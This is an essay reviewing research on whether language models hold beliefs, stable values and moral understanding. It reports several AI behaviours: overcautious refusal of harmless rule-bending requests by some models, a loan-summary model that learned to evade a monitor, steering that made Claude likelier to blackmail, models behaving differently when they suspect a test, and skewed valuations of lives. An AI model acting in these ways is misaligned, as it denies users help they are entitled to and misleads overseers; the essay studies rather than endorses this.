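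This is a good argument against studying only internal states, and Friedman and Duede accept that work on a model's internals can produce important results. It is weaker against Herrmann and Levinstein, whose standard of use already requires a state to influence behaviour. A functionalist can't replace internal evidence with behavioural evidence, because Blockhead could pass any test of changing stakes. We need behavioural evidence to establish what a belief does, and internal evidence to establish whether some state in the model does it.

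### Deception detectors without labelled cases

The lack of known examples matters most for detecting deception. Smith and colleagues want a detector for *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test one, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model was deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have these cases.

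Misleading behaviour can occur without any intent to deceive. A stick insect misleads birds by its appearance, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. The model could have been hiding its reasons, but it could also have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants without representing the monitor.

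Role play makes labelling harder still. In one example from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was and included stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this answer a lie, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini prompts from the benchmark and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have raised that suspicion, so the guesses don't prove that the model was suspicious while playing the part.

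Contradicting an earlier answer isn't proof of lying either, because a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, and after the MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest.

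Some models write out a plan to deceive before they answer, and those cases are easy to label. But a detector tested only on those cases might be responding to text about deception, and it could miss a model that deceives without writing out a plan.

We can often infer what an animal believes because we are fairly sure what it wants. If a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and in an ordinary chat it does nothing except write. Smith and colleagues think models that take actions may provide clearer evidence. If a coding agent reports that a backup succeeded, but then makes another backup before deleting anything, it may not believe its own report. Or it may just be in the habit of making two backups. To rule that out, we would have to see what it does when the first backup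 really has succeeded.

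## Do language models have stable values?

A single careful act, like a single answer that raters approve of, has too many possible explanations to show that a model holds a particular value. A coding agent that makes a second backup before deleting someone's files could have many reasons for it. The case that it values the safety of people's data is much stronger if it does the same for other people's files, in other kinds of project, however the instructions are worded, and even when the extra backup makes it late.

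A value has to persist through irrelevant changes of wording and setting. It also has to carry some weight against other goals, though it needn't always outweigh them. An agent that skips a second backup because a hospital needs its server back within a minute may still value the data, but one that skips it to save one second probably doesn't. The value also has to influence what the agent does, not only what it writes when asked about its values.

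### Valuing, judging and feeling

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes between wanting something, judging it to be good, and feeling pleasure or displeasure. You can judge that exercise is valuable and never do any, or value honesty and feel wretched whenever you have to be honest. Some people with addictions may strongly want something, get it, and feel little or no pleasure.

Studies of language models often can't distinguish goals from value judgements or beliefs. Williams discusses a 2026 experiment by Ren and colleagues that gave models pairs of conversation transcripts, formatted as if the models had taken part, and asked which conversation had made them happier. The answers were reasonably coherent. But a model that consistently picks creative work over clerical work might have a goal of doing creative work, or it might only have a judgement that such work is worth more,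 or a belief about what a cheerful assistant would enjoy.

Something that resembles a feeling may also be a poor guide to what a model pursues. Williams also describes an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, in which strengthening Claude's internal representation of "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail someone. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely.

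### Value questionnaires and everyday replies

Psychologists often measure people's values by asking them how well short descriptions fit them. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave questionnaires of this kind to eight open-weight models. Two covered ten values, such as benevolence and power, and two covered the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

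They then took 104 real requests that people had sent to chatbots, online forums or an advice column, and calculated the probability each model gave to each of five possible replies. A reply counted as expressing benevolence if people who scored high on benevolence tended to say it matched their own thinking. If a model gave such replies high probabilities, benevolence ranked high in its everyday profile.

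The table gives the average agreement between rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and everyday replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |

A model's answers to one questionnaire are therefore a good guide to its answers to another, but a poor guide to which replies it favours. The averages cover large differences between models. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the agreement between questionnaire answers and everyday replies was about 0.7 for both values and traits, while for the larger Gemma 3 model it was 0.26 for values and −0.50 for traits. The figures for single models are rough because there are only five traits to rank.

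Some of the drop must come from the change of format, since two questionnaires resemble each other more than either resembles a request for advice. Song and colleagues found that the two kinds of test are related in people, whose questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with, but the connection was modest. The value that a reply expressed accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's ratings, against 2% expected by chance, so people might also fall well short of 0.74. It accounted for no more of the variation in the models' probabilities than would be expected by chance.

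The study also fixed the everyday replies in advance, so it measured how much a model favoured certain replies, not what the model would have written. The replies were at least plausible, since the best of the five typically came fourth when the researchers ranked them with ten that the model wrote itself.

### Recognising what a question measures

Models' questionnaire answers looked orderly partly because it is obvious what the questions measure. "Has a forgiving nature", for example, is clearly about agreeableness. The models could usually identify the value or trait behind a questionnaire item, but they did little better than guessing when identifying the one behind an everyday reply. A model that recognises several questions as being about kindness can answer them all in the same approved way, even if it has no general tendency to be kind.

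Song and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting the items. For instance, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the traits explained 24% of the variation in answers to the personality questionnaire, down from 49%. For the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, but this is weaker evidence because only five of the eight models showed a drop.

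The researchers also told models to answer as various kinds of people, such as someone over 80. On the longer values questionnaire, that instruction shifted the models' answers in much the same direction as real older Europeans' answers differ from the average. The probabilities of everyday replies did not shift that way, so the models' information about how old people answer questionnaires didn't carry over to those replies.

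A model can suspect that it is being tested without recognising which trait the test measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often seemed to suspect a test when asked who had written the MASK prompts. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, whatever the test measures. Rewording the items makes the trait harder to recognise but may do nothing to stop the model suspecting a test.

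### Do preferences become more coherent as models grow?

Researchers can make a model choose between outcomes instead of asking it about kindness. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models this way, using 500 outcomes that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers.

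Their formula treats each utility as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, to allow for some inconsistency:

$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts the fraction into a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5 and the kayak a mean of −0.5, each with a variance of 1. The fraction is then 2 divided by 1.41, and the model should choose the fall in poverty 92% of the time.

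The utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, any three outcomes would have a 25% chance of forming a cycle, but for the largest models the chance was below 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

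Some of these preferences were ugly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Probably nobody trained it to value lives this way, so the finding is evidence that a model can have preferences its developers didn't intend.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or put a long software log before the question. Other studies, cited in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), found models' answers much less stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that scores for models' cultural values were highly unstable across formats and phrasings, and Shu and colleagues found that switching the order of the answers or negating a statement made models less consistent.

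These results conflict less than they seem to. *Utility Engineering* presents each pair of outcomes in both orders and pools the answers. If a model always picks the first option, its pooled answers split 50–50, so it appears indifferent rather than self-contradictory. Pooling is a sensible way to cancel that habit when measuring what the model prefers on average, but it tells you little about the answer one user will get. Order also matters less when one outcome is far better than the other, as with poverty and the kayak.

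### A transitivity test of moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the two orders separate in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They tested whether models' moral choices are transitive, meaning that a model that treats A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, also treats A as worse than C. If choices aren't transitive, no ranking of the wrongs can explain them.

The models read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of acts and had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which act was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. One pair described a woman swerving to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

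Comparing each of the seven principles with every other takes 21 pairs. The researchers wrote six sets of these pairs, ranging from the most serious violations to the mildest, and presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets per model. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning, and read the probabilities each model assigned to the answers "1" and "2" instead of asking each question repeatedly.

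| Test | What a set of choices must fit | Sets that passed, all models (of 60) | GPT-5.2 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 | 10 |
| High certainty | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 | 6 |
| Random utility | A mixture of several rankings | 13 | 5 |

The 36 passes out of 60 are far more than random choices would produce, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive, so a model choosing at random would pass the weakest test about once in 400 sets.

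The rankings were much less stable. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Any change counted, even two neighbouring principles swapping places, but some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical care went from first to sixth. Grok treated running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven acts when the pairs were in one order, but as less bad than the bake sale when they were reversed.

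A habit of favouring one position in a pair could explain a reversal like that, and could even create a transitive ranking. If the same acts kept coming first in their pairs, a model that always answered "1" would rank them highest without comparing how wrong the acts were.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models now passed both the weak utility test and the random utility test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

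The researchers call this an aggregation artifact. That seems right if someone uses the average to predict a particular choice, but it may be too harsh if they use it to describe a tendency, since averaging the two orders removes the effect of favoring an option for its position, and the acts differed between sets. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings from individual sets, so there was some tendency to describe. However, people had rated the violations of physical care as more serious than those of loyalty in every set, so the models may have been responding to how bad the acts were rather than which principle they violated.

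This test can't show whether reasoning makes the choices more orderly. Passing it would also be necessary but not sufficient to show that a model weighs moral values, because a model could produce a perfect ranking by a process unrelated to morality.

### Several rankings in one model

Inconsistent choices may come from several consistent rankings. Suppose a club's members rank three holiday destinations. A third rank them Rome, Oslo, Cairo; a third rank them Oslo, Cairo, Rome; and a third rank them Cairo, Rome, Oslo. Two thirds then prefer Rome to Oslo, two thirds prefer Oslo to Cairo, and two thirds prefer Cairo to Rome, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent.

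Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a language model resembles the club because it learned from millions of writers with incompatible values. They repeatedly gave seven open-weight models four kinds of choice. In one, the model had to choose which of two people a runaway car would hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

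Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the cycles, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. A mixture can do this without fitting every choice exactly, so the result is consistent with the low pass rate on Wasson and colleagues' random utility test.

One ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required the equivalent of almost five. OLMo 3 7B's answers also required almost five when it was asked which of two American cities has more people. That question is factual, so those rankings are unlikely to reflect different values. Extra rankings can result from confusion or missing knowledge, so finding them doesn't show that a model contains several sets of values.

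### The same choice in a different task

Any sensible chooser would ignore typing errors and swapped options. In real use, the surrounding task changes too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

The task changed the models' choices far more than rewording the prompt did. When the models compared countries on qualities such as beauty or "better vibes", all five favoured poorer regions more than their average in the video script task, and less than their average when there was no context. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed the most. So the usual test, a bare question, measures the preferences a model shows in that setting rather than giving a neutral reading of them.

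They also repeated the *Utility Engineering* method with 50 outcomes. The order stayed broadly the same, but the finer rankings within a subject often changed. The implied exchange rates also changed, typically by a factor of about 2.5. If ten lives in one region were worth one life in another when the model wrote an essay, the figure might be four or 25 when it wrote a news article.

Some of this variation is reasonable. A model writing a script for someone else may choose what that person would say, as a speechwriter does, without changing its own view. That can justify different answers about a country's vibes, but it is a weak justification for different answers about the number of lives, because no style of writing gives a reason to change those. It doesn't justify any change in the models' comparisons of life expectancy, which also varied between some of the tasks.

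### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they choose. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes such as saving people of one nationality or another. The utilities estimated from these choices predicted an average of 94% of each model's further choices, so by that measure the preferences were very coherent.

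Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
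|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better, since they did so when the prompt urged them to. Offering a preferred outcome made no reliable difference.

A charitable explanation is that many of the less preferred outcomes also involved saving lives, and a decent person would try equally hard to save Kenyans or Canadians, even if a forced choice revealed a slight preference. But Zhou and Ackerman also report that a preferred outcome produced no better work than no outcome at all, which is harder to explain if the model cares about that outcome.

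Recognising the test could also have affected these results, but in the opposite direction from the questionnaires. No sponsor was really going to fund anything, so a model that treated the competition as fiction would have had no reason to write better for a cause it valued, and its values would have seemed weaker than they were. Harmful outcomes still made the writing worse even though they were also fictional, but training to avoid helping with harm could explain that.

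Effort is also only one kind of action. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. A stated preference seems better evidence of what a model will recommend than of what it will put effort into.

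### Values expressed in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Anthropic, 2025) examined over 300,000 conversations between Claude and its users instead of using artificial tests. It found 3,307 different values expressed in Claude's replies. Claude often mirrored the user's values and strongly resisted them in about 3% of conversations.

An expressed value is a feature of a reply. If one user wants an ambitious-sounding cover letter and another wants help turning down a promotion to see more of his children, Claude may express ambition in the first reply and commitment to family in the second. Those replies alone give us little reason to say that Claude holds either value. The count of 3,307 values depends on what people asked for and on how finely the researchers divided the themes.

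Mirroring a user's values is especially weak evidence that Claude holds them, because the user's values already explain the reply, and mirroring can become sycophancy. Strong resistance is more informative because a wish to go along with the user can't explain it, though a narrow habit of refusing certain requests could. To get better evidence that Claude holds the values it expresses, researchers would have to give it the same request from users with different values and see which commitments it keeps, including when keeping them makes the user unhappy.

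### People's values shift with framing too

Someone who thinks models have values can reply that people would also do badly on many of these tests. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain, but most rejected the same programme when the description said that 400 would die. Few people would conclude from this that the participants didn't value human life. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that the order of scenarios affects people's moral judgements too, and leave open whether the effects are larger in models.

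The reply shows that a value can survive some framing effects, so a single reversal can't prove that a model has no values. It doesn't show that the effects in language models are small enough for a value to survive them. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral judgements were transitive under suitable statistical models. We also have other evidence of what people value. Someone who is swayed by Tversky and Kahneman's framing may have spent twenty years as a paramedic, and her career is far better evidence of her values than her answer to the puzzle. For language models, forced choices are still a large part of the evidence.

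How much stability to demand depends on what you think a value is:

| Account of value | What has to be stable | What would count against a model having the value |
|---|---|---|
| A stable structure of preferences, as in *Do LLMs Have Values?* | The ranking of outcomes across many contexts | Exchange rates between lives that depend on the writing task |
| Dispositionalism | How the model acts in ordinary circumstances, with room for lapses | Acting the same way whether or not the valued thing is at stake |
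| Interpretationism | Enough of the behaviour for the value to be the best way to predict it | Choices that are easier to predict from the order of the options |
| Functionalism | An internal state that pushes towards the valued thing, even if other states sometimes outweigh it | Altering that state without changing what the model chooses or does |
| Genuine care, as in Anthropic's constitution | A commitment for the right reasons, even when it is costly | A commitment that disappears when approval no longer depends on it |

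The first account requires consistent rankings, while interpretationism is compatible with a lot of inconsistency, and even with a model having one set of values when writing news and another when writing video scripts. That may be the better description if values belong to a conversation or a persona and not to the network. For functionalists, unstable answers don't settle whether a model has values. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that could predict a model's utilities from its activations, but, as with truth probes, this doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

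On the more permissive accounts of preference, a large model that chooses a fall in poverty over a kayak in every language, format and task can reasonably be said to prefer it, though this doesn't show that the model would act to bring it about. The experiments have found far too little stability to support the more precise claim that the same model values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, because the ratio changes with the writing task.

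## Can any test score show moral understanding?

A model could choose a fall in poverty over a kayak in every language and format without understanding why poverty matters. To find out whether models understand this, researchers test their moral reasoning directly. The researchers disagree sharply about the results, partly because people use "moral awareness" to mean at least three different things.

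### Three senses of moral awareness

Take the nurse who sees a label listing ten times the usual dose.

- She *notices* what matters morally if the dose catches her attention and the colour of the label doesn't.
- She *grasps why* it matters if she sees that the injection could kill someone who is relying on her. She would then also worry about a normal dose meant for a different patient.
- She has *conscious moral experience* if she feels alarm at the danger, or would feel guilty about keeping quiet.

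Tests of language models mostly address whether a model notices moral considerations and, less often, whether it grasps why they matter. They don't measure conscious experience. A model's statement that it would feel guilty isn't evidence of such experience, because the text it was trained on is enough to explain the statement.

Philosophers dispute whether a system could understand why something is wrong without feeling anything. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether an unfeeling model that judged well would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, and whether finding emotion-like mechanisms behind a model's judgements would support the theory. A test score alone can't settle this, because a sentimentalist can deny that an unfeeling model makes moral judgements.

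### Moral understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that you can know that something is wrong without understanding why. If a friend you trust tells you not to buy from a certain shop, you may know that buying there is wrong and still be unable to judge any other shop.

On Hills's account, understanding why something is wrong involves a group of abilities. Suppose it is wrong for a receptionist to read a patient's file out of curiosity, because the patient is entitled to privacy. Someone who understands this can:

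- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- work out that it is wrong when she hears what the receptionist did to the patient's privacy
- give the right reason when she hears only that it is wrong
- do the same in similar cases, such as a teacher looking up the grades of a neighbour's child.

Researchers can test every item on this list. Explanations of familiar wrongs are the easiest to fake, since the training text contains thousands of them. Answers about similar but new cases are harder to fake, because a memorised explanation of medical privacy doesn't cover the case of the neighbour's child.

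### Performance without competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (Nature, February 2026), draws a related distinction between moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. These definitions follow the explanation in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news service, which had help from the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper.

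An experiment that Lazar describes shows how a model can give the right answer without responding to the reasons for it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar asked models for help getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or an exception was justified, and helping would harm nobody. In the control cases, refusing was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. If you looked only at the control cases, those models would seem to be responding to the reasons against helping. But if those reasons explained the refusals, the models should have refused much less often when the reasons were absent.

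xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many of the harmful requests too. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they also refused some people they should have helped. Lazar blames the way developers train the models rather than a lack of ability. A model might explain well why a rule is absurd and still refuse to help anyone break it. He therefore separates *analytical* competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from *practical* competence, which is acting on them. Most tests measure only analytical competence.

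Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model can imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Models have trained on many published dilemmas and the commentary about them, so a good answer to a famous dilemma may just be recall.

Moral cases also have many dimensions, and a competent judge has to respond to the relevant ones. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not when you are hiding a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Models sometimes respond to irrelevant features, such as a question's format. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a short open reply. A good or bad score can therefore be partly a result of the format.

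The last obstacle is pluralism, meaning that moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Researchers therefore can't always say which answer a competent model should give. Haas and colleagues suggest that solving this problem may take a global effort to write tests for particular cultures, and they don't think a cleverer question can solve it.

### A father who donates sperm to his son

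Haas and colleagues propose getting round the facsimile problem with cases that are unlikely to be in the training text and that resemble something else. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one in which a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's partner can have a child.

This case superficially resembles incest, because the child will be the genetic half-sibling of the man who brings it up, and a description of the case contains many of the words used to describe incest. But two of the main reasons against incest don't apply. No relatives have sex, and the child's genetic parents are unrelated, so inbreeding doesn't raise the child's risk of inherited disease. Other moral questions remain, such as whether anyone pressured the couple, what they will tell the child, and how the grandfather will behave towards it.

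A model that condemns the donation because of inbreeding has matched the case to the wrong pattern. But a model that approves of it hasn't yet shown much, since it might approve of any medical procedure between consenting adults. Changing the details gives a better test:

| Change to the case | Should the assessment change? |
|---|---|
| The donor is the woman's own father | Yes, because the child's genetic parents are now close relatives |
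| The father threatened to disinherit his son unless he agreed | Yes, because the son didn't agree freely |
| The clinic does the procedure on a Tuesday | No |
| The person asking calls it "basically incest" | No |

These variations test Hills's last ability because each is similar but not identical to the original case. People can still reasonably disagree about the original. A model that opposed all sperm donation for a coherent reason would also pass if it answered that a threat made things worse.

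Newspapers have now described the case and explained the right response to it, so a later model's training data could include the explanation. Researchers will have to keep writing new examples, because published ones soon become familiar.

### What do people rate when they rate moral advice?

May says recent studies have found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Some people have concluded from such results that models have moral expertise, but May thinks that conclusion is premature.

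Many of these studies are versions of the Moral Turing Test, in which judges compare moral responses from people and machines without knowing which is which. In some versions, such as the one used in Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), the judges guess the source. This doesn't measure moral quality, since judges could identify a model because its answers are unusually good. In other versions, judges say which response is better. Dillion and colleagues used this kind of test to compare a model with an ethicist in 2025, and they claimed only that the model rivalled the ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise.

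Such ratings measure what a reader can judge from the response, such as whether advice about an ageing parent is clear and kind, and whether it overlooks something obvious. She can't tell whether the considerations it mentions produced the advice, or whether the model would say the same if they were absent. Lazar also doubts that people's choices between two responses deserve much weight, because length and style often sway them. Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted more wrong answers once training had made those answers more convincing. That error could be detected because the questions had correct answers, but with moral advice there is often nothing to check the ratings against.

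High ratings are still evidence of good moral performance, at least on the kinds of question that people asked, because advice that ignored the ageing parent's own wishes would probably get low ratings.

### What 69 studies tested

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral abilities. Their search ended in July 2025, so newer work could look different.

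| What the researchers did | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Tested the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer, such as a majority view | 52 |
| Asked for a justification | 33 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether the model weighed the relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
| Tested whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict | 0 |

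Agreeing with people's moral verdicts is weak evidence of moral understanding. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would repeat their usual mistakes, so we wouldn't call it good at maths. Reasonable people also disagree on many moral questions, so the reference answer depends on whom the researchers asked and how they combined the replies. Snoswell and colleagues would instead look for what we expect of reasonable people: acceptable verdicts, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and understandable mistakes.

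Almost all the papers also used tidy cases whose writers had already picked out the relevant facts for the model. "A nurse sees that a label lists ten times the usual dose" points straight to the problem, whereas on a real ward the label is one of dozens of things in view. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, only one paper gave models raw information and made them pick out what mattered.

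The zero in the last row is the most serious gap, because moral competence, as Haas and colleagues define it, depends on what produced the output. Researchers could start to fill it with simple follow-up questions. If a model says that the sperm donation is wrong because the son's partner didn't know about it, they could tell the model that she did know and ask again. If the model keeps its verdict but gives a new reason, that suggests the verdict didn't depend on the original one. One such switch is weak evidence, since an act can be wrong for several reasons, but a model that switches every time is probably inventing its reasons after the fact.

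Researchers also disagree about what they are testing. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a page from Lazar's MINT Lab, points out that benchmarks define moral competence differently, which leads to different conclusions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that we can't say whether AI could make us morally better until we have settled what moral competence is. A single overall score does seem to require a settled definition, but researchers can measure a narrower ability, such as noticing, without one.

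### Noticing what matters among the details

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested five abilities separately: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. Six models and a group of ordinary people wrote answers, and about 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model.

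In the first experiment, the 12 cases came from published collections. In the second, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided loaded words such as "steal". They also added answers from professional philosophers.

| Ability | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 models better than people | 3 models worse |
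| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No clear difference |
| Reaching a judgement | 1 better | No clear difference |
| Recognising missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, so their results can be converted into the chance of winning a comparison. On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o had about a 58% chance of beating the human answer in the published cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 53% chance in the published cases and about 41% in the new cases, the lowest of any model.

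They conclude that ordinary tests overestimate models because those tests remove the need to work out what is relevant. This is plausible, but the second experiment also introduced new cases, neutral wording, irrelevant details, and raters who mostly lived in Britain rather than North America. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new cases, which might have given an advantage to OpenAI's two models, neither of which fell behind people.

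The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first attempt. But the raters were ordinary people, and they didn't rate the philosophers above other people on any of the five abilities. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the raters may have been unable to tell. The raters also disagreed a lot. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of them chose the more popular answer in each comparison, when random choice would have given a little over 60%.

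Lazar, who worked on the study, now considers 12 cases far too few. He and his colleagues have since built a set of 1,000. They had models list the relevant features of each case, then list them again after irrelevant details, a chat transcript or emotional distractions were added. Capable models gave largely the same list both times, but the additions badly disrupted the answers of a very small model with half a billion parameters. Lazar thinks that identifying morally relevant features in short texts may be a basically solved problem, or that the test isn't hard enough to expose what models still get wrong.

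Matching lists show that distractions didn't change which features the models listed, but the models could have listed the wrong features each time. Distractions could also still affect their judgements. In a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two studies may have used different models. But if one model did both, it would list the same facts each time and still change its verdict because of irrelevant context. A test that only checks which facts a model lists would miss this failure of competence.

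### MoReBench and its scoring criteria

MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the most ambitious test so far. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, and philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each one. The 500 public dilemmas have 10 to 30 criteria each. The model being tested writes an analysis, and another model decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. More important criteria carry more weight, and some subtract points for faults such as harmful advice. If a dilemma had three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, an analysis that met only the first and third would score 4 out of 6, or 67%.

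Strong models score about 60% to 75%. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a summary for the research group Scale Labs, states that such systems "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". That is an assumption behind the test, not a result of it. A score of 70% shows that the model's analysis left out some of what the philosophers wanted, as another philosopher's analysis might.

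Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the scores make models look worse than they are, because the philosophers had to list criteria while the models had to write an essay. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models list criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how many of the philosophers' criteria appeared in the models' lists.

| Model | Essay score | Share of philosophers' points in the model's list |
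|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Some combined two demands, such as requiring a plan to be "suitable and humane". They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. When they rescored the models' original essays against the revised criteria, the average rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

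This is good evidence that the original scores underestimated what models can identify. A score of 70% doesn't prove that a model misses nearly a third of what matters in a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar add that nobody knows what people would score on the essay task, so 60% could be worse than, equal to or better than a human score.

Their results can also be interpreted in two ways. Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3.2 3B are small, old models, yet their lists were nearly as complete as those of the leading models. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% on the essays and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Perhaps even tiny models have most of the moral knowledge these dilemmas require, or perhaps the tasks have become too easy to distinguish a good analysis from a mediocre one. A criterion like "considers the effects on everyone involved" suits almost any dilemma, so a list of such points could cover much of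 what a philosopher wrote without showing any grasp of the case. An essay writer must select what matters most and connect it to a conclusion, and the small models did much worse at that under the original criteria.

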